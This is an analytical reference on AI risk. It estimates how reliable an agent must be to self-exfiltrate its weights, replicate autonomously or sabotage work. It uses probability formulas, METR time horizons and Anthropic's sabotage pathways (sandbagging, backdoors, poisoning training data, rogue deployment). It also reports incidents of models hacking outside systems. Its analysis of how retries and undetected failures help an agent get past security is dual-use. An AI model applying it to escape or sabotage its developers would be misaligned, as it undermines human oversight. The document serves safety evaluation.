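# How much reliability self-exfiltration, autonomous replication and sabotage actually require

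## The three behaviours and why reliability matters to them

Self-exfiltration, autonomous replication and sabotage are three ways an AI agent could act against the people responsible for it. An agent self-exfiltrates when it copies itself out of its developer's control. It replicates when it sets up further copies and keeps them running, and it commits sabotage when it damages work that somebody trusted it with. AI developers and outside evaluators study all three as possible routes to a loss of human control. The danger an agent poses depends partly on how often it fails. A developer who knows that an agent finishes a third of its long tasks still has to decide whether that rate is low enough to be safe, and the answer differs between the three behaviours.

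### Agents, harnesses and weights

A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps without a person. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is the *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the research organisation METR, describes how the loop works. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model writes out its next action. The harness executes that action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model uses the longer prompt to choose again. A task of a hundred actions takes a hundred turns of this loop, and a mistake on the fifth turn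 can mislead the model on every later turn.

The *weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Anyone may download an "open-weight" model, such as those in the Qwen family, but developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and let customers exchange text with the model. This affects what counts as an agent copying itself, because an agent that copied only its harness to a new machine would still need the developer's servers for every step, and the developer could cut it off. If it also copied the weights, it would need only the new machine.

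AI agents are considerably more capable than they were in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on work inside the company, estimated that in October agents on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A September 2026 OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that in November Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

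According to the same sources, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but 25% of those to write code for serving models. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July had involved at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some of the rise since March may reflect a change in what researchers choose to delegate.

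### Self-exfiltration, autonomous replication and sabotage

*Self-exfiltration* is a model copying its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. For example, an agent that helps maintain a company's computing cluster might send the weights file to a rented server outside the company. In a 2023 post excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explained why this would be serious even if nothing else happened. A developer generally controls a model that runs on its own servers, but once the model runs on someone else's, the developer can only appeal to the owners of those servers, who may not reply. Leike thought exfiltration would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to track down.

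It is less certain what an escaped model would do next. Leike expected it to fall behind newer models and perhaps run a business, quite possibly a criminal one, to pay for its computing. Leike also pointed out that good security has a drawback, because a model would have to be more capable to escape it and could therefore do more harm afterwards.

*Autonomous replication* is an agent setting up working copies of itself on new machines, which can do the same in turn. For example, an agent might earn money from freelance programming, rent a second server with the proceeds, install its weights and harness there and start the copy, which begins earning the rent for a third. According to Kinniment and colleagues, such an agent has to make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and recognise when a strategy is failing so that it can switch to another.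 *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent breaks into a machine instead of renting one and then copies its weights, harness and prompt onto it. On either definition, disabling the original soon isn't enough to contain the agent because, as Air and colleagues observed, defenders would have to disable every copy.

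Self-exfiltration and replication often appear together in discussions of AI risk, but each can occur without the other. An open-weight model can replicate without exfiltrating anything, since its weights are already public. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left exfiltration out of their threshold so that the threshold would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole the weights. Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which cannot reach their own weights, so they had the agents copy the weights of a Qwen model instead. Such a test measures whether an agent can break into a machine and install a model there, not whether it could get its own weights out of its developer's data centre. A model could also exfiltrate its weights without replicating, if the copy sat on a disk with no hardware to run it.

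*Sabotage* is an agent deliberately damaging or weakening work, systems or decisions it has access to. For example, an agent that reviews a company's code could approve a change that it knows contains a dangerous flaw. The agent doesn't need to move anything out of the company or get a new machine, because its job already gives it the access it needs.

Deliberate sabotage is hard to identify because agents also approve flawed code by accident. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that assignments which look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so a flaw in the product is weak evidence of intent. Evaluators therefore need strict rules for what to count. *Fig* (2026), which concerns automated tests of how agents behave towards one another, includes such rules in its scoring guide. Its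 definition of sabotage is narrower than the one above and covers only acts that deliberately reduce another agent's ability to reach its objective. Under the guide, a failed attempt still counts as an attempt, but an attempt counts as a success only if it reduced the other agent's ability. Neither a change in the score nor the agent's own account is enough to establish an attempt or a success.

### Propensity, capability and opportunity

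An agent that could do one of these things might never do it. Air and colleagues separate *propensity*, whether a system seeks to replicate, from *capability*, whether it can succeed if it tries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds a third consideration, *opportunity*, and calls the first two *motive* and *means*. Motive is whether agents might attempt harmful actions, means is what harmful actions they could take, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards around it. The scheme, which METR applied to rogue deployments (sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission), suits sabotage equally well. The code reviewer might have no inclination to let the flaw through, might fail to recognise it, or might approve it only for a human colleague to catch it later.

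Published success rates usually measure capability alone. In the 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues, the models often refused tasks such as phishing. The researchers wanted to test ability rather than willingness, so human overseers replaced each refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and let the run continue. Air and colleagues excluded refusals when they calculated success rates, and they gave their target machines a single easy weakness and no layers of defence. Rates from such experiments are conditional on the agent trying and meeting almost no resistance. To estimate the chance of an actual incident, one would have to multiply the rate by the probability of an attempt and then by the probability that the safeguards fail.

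Evidence about propensity comes from other sources, including accidents. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, assigned a benchmark of hacking problems, broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports OpenAI's first account, in which the model apparently broke in because Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. Nobody had told it to attack an outside company. On that account, the attempt came from pursuing an ordinary assignment too far rather than from a goal of escaping.

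Propensity also affects how much reliability a model needs, because it determines how often the model tries. A model that attempts something forbidden on one task in 10,000 would look very well behaved in most tests, but it would make about a hundred attempts over a million tasks.

This reference is mostly about capability, or how often an agent must succeed for its attempts to be dangerous. Opportunity also matters when attempts fail, since an agent may not get another try if somebody notices the failure. The chapters that follow mostly assume that the model tries and leave aside why, which is a large subject of its own.

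### Two opposed intuitions

Many people who have watched agents work doubt that one could carry out a long, secret and technically demanding project, and the evidence that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer supports them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that this happens because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The pattern also suggested to Ord that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord's argument assumed a constant rate of failure. Ord has since dropped that assumption, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports, but more steps still bring more chances to fail, whether or not the rate is constant.

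Ramez Naam updated this argument in November 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents, and concluded that agents can only handle far shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than any benchmark. Escaping from a well-defended company would presumably be messier still. An agent would have to deal with unfamiliar systems and people trying to stop it, and would probably have no colleague to ask for help when it got stuck. On this view, an agent attempting a long harmful project would fail at some step, so the incompetence of today's agents offers a good deal of protection.

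People who work in security tend to start from the attacker's ability to try many times. A burglar who tries every door in the street needs only one to be open. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay about contests between hostile and defensive AI systems, calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defence has to secure many weak points while the attack needs only one success. An agent can run at any hour, in many copies, and repeat an attempt without getting bored. Employers need high reliability because they bear the consequences of each failure. Ord remarks that useful work may call for success rates of 99% or even 99.9999%. If failures have no consequences for an agent, a success rate too low for useful work might be ample for a theft.

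Both views can be right about the same agent. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a single run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it is more likely to fail than succeed. If the agent can start over and make five independent tries in total, the chance that all five fail is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Retrying does not make every project likely to succeed, however. With thirty steps, a single run succeeds about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is only about 20%.

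The figure of 88% assumes that the five tries are independent, but an agent that has failed at a task may fail again for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 35% could mean that the agent always gets through 35% of defences and never gets through the others. Trying the same defence five times would then be no more likely to succeed than trying it once. If the agent instead tried five unrelated defences, it would still have an 88% chance of getting through at least one. This is one reason to expect persistence to help an agent looking for any weak server on the internet more than an agent facing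 a single developer's security.

The calculation also assumes the agent can fail up to four times without consequence. If the developer notices the first failure and shuts the agent down, the agent gets only one try, and its chance of success is back to 35%.

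## Sorting dangerous actions by how success depends on their steps

The agent in the last example had either a 35% or an 88% chance at the same ten-step project, depending on whether it could start again after a failure. Harmful projects differ in whether they allow another try, whether they need every step to work, and whether they ever finish. Six classes cover most of these differences, and each has a formula that calculates a result for the whole project from the success rate on one step. The formulas assume that steps and tries are independent, but real ones often aren't.

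### Six classes and their formulas

A *single act*, whether easy or very hard, has only one step, so the whole project succeeds with that step's probability, p. For example, a cook who flips pancakes correctly nine times in ten has a 90% chance of flipping the next one correctly.

Someone calling restaurants for a table on a busy Saturday needs only one to say yes. This is *one success among n tries*. If each call succeeds with probability p, all n calls fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per call, twenty calls give a 64% chance of a table.

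In a *chain with no second chances*, every step must work the first time. A traveller with four tight connections on the last trains of the day must make all four to get home. The probability of success is the product of the step rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ for a chain of m steps. The average step rate can be a poor guide to this product. Twenty steps at 95% each give a success rate of about 36%. Nineteen steps at 99% and one at 20% also average 95%, but their product is only about 17%, because it can't exceed the rate of the hardest step.

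A *chain with retries* also needs every step to work, but allows up to r tries at each. Most furniture assembly is like this, because a person who puts a panel in backwards can take it out and turn it round. A step with success rate pᵢ fails only if all r tries fail, so the chain's probability of success is the product of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ʳ over all steps. This formula applies only if the agent notices that a step went wrong before building on the mistake. Ord suggests that agents recover poorly from earlier errors. If so, many actions that look like chains with retries are closer to the class with no second chances.

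*Sustained operation* has no last step. A market stall, for example, has to cover its rent every month. If the chance of being forced to close is a constant h each month, the stall survives T months with probability (1 − h)ᵀ. This is the same formula as for a chain in which each month is a step. However, an agent that completes a chain has succeeded, whereas an operation with any constant monthly risk of closure will eventually fail.

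The last class is *many small acts* whose effects add up, so a single failure matters little. If N acts each succeed with probability p, and each success adds a gain g, the expected total is N × p × g. A volunteer who offers leaflets to 1,000 commuters with a 90% success rate will give away about 900, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 20. At 45%, it would be about 450. Halving the success rate halves the expected total, whereas halving the success rate of each step in a long chain would reduce the chance of overall success to almost nothing.

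The table applies all six formulas to an agent with a 90% step rate. For sustained operation, this means a 90% chance of surviving each month. The last column gives the step rate needed for a 50% chance of success in the same case.

| Class | Formula | Case | Result at a 90% step rate | Step rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | p | One act | 90% | 50% |
| One success among n tries | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 3 tries | 99.9% | 21% |
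| Chain with no second chances | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ | 20 steps | 12% | 97% |
| Chain with retries | Product of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ʳ | 20 steps, up to 3 tries at each | 98% | 68% |
| Sustained operation | (1 − h)ᵀ | 12 months | 28% | 94% a month |
| Many small acts | N × p × g | 1,000 acts | About 900 successes | No threshold |

The two chains have the same twenty steps, yet the agent completes one 12% of the time and the other 98% of the time. Retrying a step helps far more than restarting the project. If the agent had to start over after each mistake, three attempts would give it only a 32% chance of finishing, because it would face all twenty steps again each time. For someone judging an agent, finding out what happens after a failed step is therefore at least as important as measuring precisely how often each step succeeds.

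Many real projects have stages in several classes. An agent might need to succeed once in several tries to get into a system, then complete a chain of steps there, then keep operating for a year. The chance of completing the project is the product of the chances of completing each stage. With the figures in the table, it would be about 3% if no step in the chain could be retried.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

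In a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) drew a simpler distinction, between harms that would require extended, highly reliable execution without detection and harms that could come from one-off actions. It found its evidence strongly reassuring about the first kind and less reassuring about the second. "Sabotage risk" here means the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and the report counts self-exfiltration as sabotage. An action is *misaligned*, roughly, if it comes from aims that the model's developer did not intend and would object to.

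The reassurance came partly from the model's mistakes. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It repeatedly made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, and it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had hallucinated. It was also bad at hiding what it was doing. An agent like that would probably fail at some point in a long chain of steps and leave evidence when it did, but these weaknesses are unlikely to matter in a short, easy act.

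Anthropic rated each possible route to harm, or *pathway*, on two scales. *Frequency* is how often the model would have to take misaligned actions, and *complexity* is how difficult the hardest of those actions would be. If a pathway requires complex actions, the model's limited capability is a reason to doubt that it could carry them out. If a pathway requires frequent actions in independent contexts, the model would need a consistent harmful goal, which Anthropic's tests of its behaviour would have had many chances to reveal.

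Neither reason applies strongly to a pathway that is low on both scales. In the pilot report, this pathway was leaking company secrets, in which an agent with access to internal documents posts them on the open internet. Anthropic considered leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

To test whether Opus 4 would leak information, researchers gave it documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. They ran eleven scenarios ten times each, and the model leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs. If the runs were independent and equally risky, the true leak rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. The scenarios were extreme, so the rate in ordinary work would presumably be much lower. But even a very low rate would produce some leaks over millions of uses, whereas a plan that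 needed the same model to misbehave in a hundred separate conversations would almost certainly fail. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were far from ruling out rare behaviour that fits within a single transcript.

According to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), an internal team and METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

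The evidence about capability is now dated. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* described a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as highly capable but not fully reliable at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Opus 4's successors might complete a chain of steps that Opus 4 would have failed. The contrast between extended execution and one-off actions is less dated, since it depends on how probabilities combine rather than on any particular model.

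### The eight pathways

Anthropic's February and August 2026 reports each consider eight pathways, which are the pilot's nine without the leaks. Each is an intermediate outcome that would make a catastrophe more likely later, and most take place inside Anthropic, where the company expects its models to get powerful access earliest. The table shows Anthropic's February ratings and, in the last column, the closest of the six classes. "Sandbagging" means deliberately performing badly, and a "backdoor" is a hidden flaw that lets someone into a system later.

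| Pathway | What the agent would do | Frequency; complexity | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do poor work on purpose across much of the research | High; low | Many small acts |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rig a few important experiments or plant very costly bugs | Low; high | Single act |
| 3. Code backdoors | Hide security flaws for later misaligned models to use | Low; high | One success among n tries |
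| 4. Poisoning training data | Slip in examples that give a successor model harmful aims | Moderate; moderate | Many small acts |
| 5. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Copy weights to an outside server and keep the model running there | Low; high | Chain with no second chances, then sustained operation |
| 6. Persistent rogue internal deployment | Run an unmonitored instance of itself on the company's systems | Moderate; high | Sustained operation |
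| 7. Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Do similar things inside another company | Varied | Depends on the act |
| 8. Decision sabotage in major governments | Slant the information that reaches officials | High; moderate | Many small acts |

Anthropic's two ratings do not determine the class. The complexity rating is based on the hardest single action, so a chain of fifty easy steps could score low, and neither rating measures whether the agent could try again. Several of the class assignments are therefore debatable.

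Diffuse sandbagging is the clearest case of an action that doesn't depend on any one step, because an agent that passes up one chance to do bad work loses almost nothing. Targeted sabotage is harder to classify. Planting one disastrous bug would be a single act. But Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment or line of research, so an agent trying to mislead its researchers about an important question might have to corrupt several results consistently, which would be a chain in which every step has to succeed.

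With backdoors, one flaw that goes undetected may be enough, and an agent that writes a lot of code has many opportunities to insert one. But the flaw has to stay in place until a later model finds it, which adds a period of sustained operation. Each attempt also risks exposing the others, since one that raises an alarm could lead to a search for more.

The effects of poisoned data add up, but perhaps only beyond some minimum number of examples. A few bad examples among millions might not change the successor at all. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to insert examples and needs 500 to get through. At a 90% success rate it would reach 500 almost every time, and at 45% it would almost never do so, because totals over so many attempts vary little. Such a minimum would make reliability matter much more than it does for sandbagging.

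Choosing the right category matters most for self-exfiltration, given the gap between 12% and 98% in the first table. Anthropic expected the initial theft to involve a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions, after which keeping the model running would take sustained effort at complex tasks. If a failed step alerts the security team, the theft is a chain without retries. A far less reliable agent could manage the theft if it can fail unnoticed and try again, which makes it a chain with retries.

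A rogue deployment also has to start before it can persist, but it is distinguished by how long it lasts. In the pilot report, Anthropic counted deployments that lasted less than a few days as targeted sabotage instead. Anthropic thought an agent misleading a government would have to slant what officials see at nearly every opportunity. But a single misleading briefing might be enough if it came just before an important decision.

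In February, Anthropic counted the model's apparent lack of harmful goals as a strong safeguard only for the three pathways in the class of many small acts. It called this a moderate safeguard for the other five. This fits the arithmetic, because an agent can do small acts unreliably and still cause much of the harm. Incompetence therefore offers little protection, but the agent would need goals that lead it to repeat the acts many times.

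### Reversible and irreversible threats

The six formulas give the chance that an action succeeds at first, but people may later be able to repair the damage. For this reason, Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The report also raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

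If a threat is reversible, people who discover it soon enough can still prevent the serious harm. Anthropic said in February that this was true of most harms from targeted sabotage. If researchers learn that an agent rigged an experiment, for example, they can run it again. The agent therefore has to do the damage and then keep it hidden until people have relied on the result, which in effect adds a period of sustained operation to the act. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of planting a flaw, the flaw needs six months to cause serious harm, and reviewers have a 10% chance of finding it each month. The chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or about 48%. If nobody could undo the effect once the agent had acted, the chance would be 90%.

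For reversible threats, Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would try repeatedly and that staff would notice at least one attempt in time to respond. It leaves diffuse sandbagging out of this argument because deliberately poor work is hard to distinguish from ordinary poor work. For sandbagging, it argues that a catastrophe is unlikely to result from sandbagging alone, and that staff might still catch it.

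The chance to catch an AI over repeated attempts is much less reassuring when the harm is irreversible, since the first success may come before the first detection. Anthropic regards self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployment as the likely routes to irreversible harm, and argues that its staff would probably detect either and limit the consequences. Self-exfiltration is hard to reverse because, as Leike noted, copies are easy to make and hard to track down. A rogue deployment is less obviously irreversible, because it runs on the company's own computers and staff could switch it off. The irreversible harm would presumably come from what it did before then, such as helping to copy the weights out.

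The distinction depends partly on time. In February Anthropic estimated that most pathways to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which it thought would probably be long enough to stop misaligned instructions from spreading among hundreds of instances of the model. That delay helps only if someone is monitoring the model. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its agents had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Some of the harms that Anthropic counts as reversible could become permanent before such a late discovery.

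The August argument also covers only misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. If a model had harmful aims across many situations and nobody had noticed, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe. thezvi disagreed even with that, arguing that such widespread misalignment could remain unknown only if the methods for detecting it had already failed. thezvi was also not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future self-exfiltration attempts, and saw no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything other than "quite bad". In the pilot report, by contrast, Anthropic had counted the limited stakes of an escape by Opus 4 as a safeguard, and suggested that the value of the warning from a failed attempt might even outweigh the damage from a successful one.

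## Turning measured success rates into the chance of finishing

The formulas for the six classes start from the success rate on a single step. Evaluators seldom have that number for a dangerous project, but they have success rates for whole tasks of known length. To estimate the chance of finishing a longer project from those rates, they must make assumptions about how success falls as tasks lengthen and how closely a second try resembles the first.

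### How evaluators measure a time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times for each task. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead. It then runs the agent six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

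A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Self-exfiltration would presumably be long in this sense, but diffuse sandbagging is a short task repeated many times, so a long horizon matters much less for it.

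### From a constant to a declining failure rate

A horizon gives the chance of success at only one task length. To predict the chance at other lengths, Ord borrowed the *hazard rate* from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In May 2025 Ord proposed that this rate is roughly constant, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), so every additional h of work halves it. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of finishing it. The risk in an hour's work is the same however one divides it, for example into six steps of ten minutes.

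The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 15% and the 99% horizon 1.4%. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time. The formula predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The formula fit the human testers less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their measured rate was still above 20%.

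In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. The estimates persuaded him because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

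The table compares the two for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Length of task | Chance of success, k = 1 | Chance of success, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 50 hours | 3% | 12% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 3% |

At ten times its horizon, the agent is about thirty times likelier to succeed if k is 0.7 than if its failure rate is constant. Over a hundred independent tries, this raises the chance of at least one success from 9% to 96%. On short tasks, the agent is less reliable if k is 0.7. It could do less than a minute and a half of work at 99% reliability, or about 0.2% of its horizon, compared with nearly nine minutes, or 1.4%, at a constant rate. So an agent might be too unreliable for routine ten-minute jobs and still have a real chance at a hundred-hour project.

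METR fits another curve, the log-logistic, which Ord notes matches the data slightly better than Hamilton's. It implies even higher success rates on tasks far longer than the horizon. A log-logistic curve that agrees with the k = 0.7 curve at 50% and 80% implies a success rate of about 12% at ten times the horizon. Depending on the curve, the estimate at that length therefore ranges from one in a thousand to one in eight. Testing which is right for an agent with a 16-hour horizon would require tasks that take a person 160 hours. The curves also differ at high success rates. In Ord's comparison, the 99% horizon was a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a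 few broken ones could distort the result.

It is also unclear why the hazard rate declines. METR's analysis uses whether an agent finished each task, not when it went wrong, so the decline is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. Perhaps an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and rarely fails afterwards. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's true half-life is 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about three hours, from which the constant model predicts a 2.5% success rate on 16-hour tasks. The real rate would be 25%, with nearly all the successes coming from the easy half. If this explains the decline, the length of a dangerous project matters less than whether the agent is good at that kind of project.

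### Why a second try often fails like the first

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also explain why, in METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

Evaluators summarise repeated tries in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *repeated-run consistency* is the chance that all of them do. (This k is unrelated to the k of the hazard curve.) For a single task, pass@k follows the formula for at least one success among n tries, and repeated-run consistency follows the formula for a chain with no second chances. For a set of tasks, evaluators should apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the average success rate gives the wrong answer unless all the tasks are equally hard.

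The error is large for GPT-5's pattern. Assume the model succeeds half the time on the middle third, so that its average is 50%. If every task had a 50% success rate, six tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time and six successes 1.6% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the figures are 66% and 34%, and even a thousand tries would not raise the chance of at least one success above 67%. This unevenness makes the agent better than its average suggests for an employer, who needs consistency, and worse for a burglar, who needs only one success in k tries (pass@k).

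Unevenness also makes an agent more likely to finish a chain of similar steps. If a project had six steps that all tested the same skill to the same degree, an agent with GPT-5's pattern would finish 34% of the time, rather than the 1.6% found by multiplying average step rates. The simple chain formula can therefore understate the danger of a long project, just as the retry formula overstates how much retrying helps.

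However, "never" in these results may mean only zero successes in six runs. An agent with a 5% success rate on a task would fail all six runs about 74% of the time, but in a hundred independent tries it would almost certainly succeed at least once. METR's tests cannot distinguish such a task from an impossible one. Anyone worried about an agent that could make hundreds of attempts would need far more runs on the tasks it appears unable to do.

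An agent can also fail repeatedly because of a limit that has little to do with its skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally allows 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per hacking task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the cap. More attempts at the sixth task under the cap would have met the same limit. Retries help most when something changes between them, such as the target, the tools or the budget.

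### Current horizons and their ceilings

METR's figures for recent models, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collected them in October 2026, are as follows. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
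| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizons are between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate would make them about a third. On the Weibull curve, these ratios correspond to a k of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the newer models' results also fit a hazard rate that declines over the course of a task. METR currently estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days.

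The longest time horizons are close to the limit of what the tests can measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. Cheating adds further doubt. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It isn't obvious which would suit a security assessment, since theft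 also involves breaking rules.

No comparable figures exist for several later models, and METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

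Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work. AISI publishes separate horizons, at an 80% success rate, for finding and exploiting security weaknesses, which is closer to what self-exfiltration might involve. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Under AISI's cap on tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest of these takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how quickly the model's reliability would fall beyond that. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

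METR's 80% horizon for an early version of the same model was only 3.1 hours. AISI tested a later version on narrower tasks, so the two results don't conflict, but relying on a single horizon can be misleading. Someone who used METR's figure to judge a ten-hour hacking project would have greatly overestimated the model's chance of failing.

### Success on real research work

Success rates on actual jobs are much lower. OpenAI's November 2026 figures for unaided research tasks provide a rough check on the hazard models. Tasks of four to eight hours take about twice as long as those of two to four, so a constant hazard rate would square the success rate, from 46% to 21% in October and from 23% to 5% in March. The measured rates fell only to 35% and 13%. A k well below 1 would explain this, but it could also happen if researchers hand over long tasks only when they look easy.

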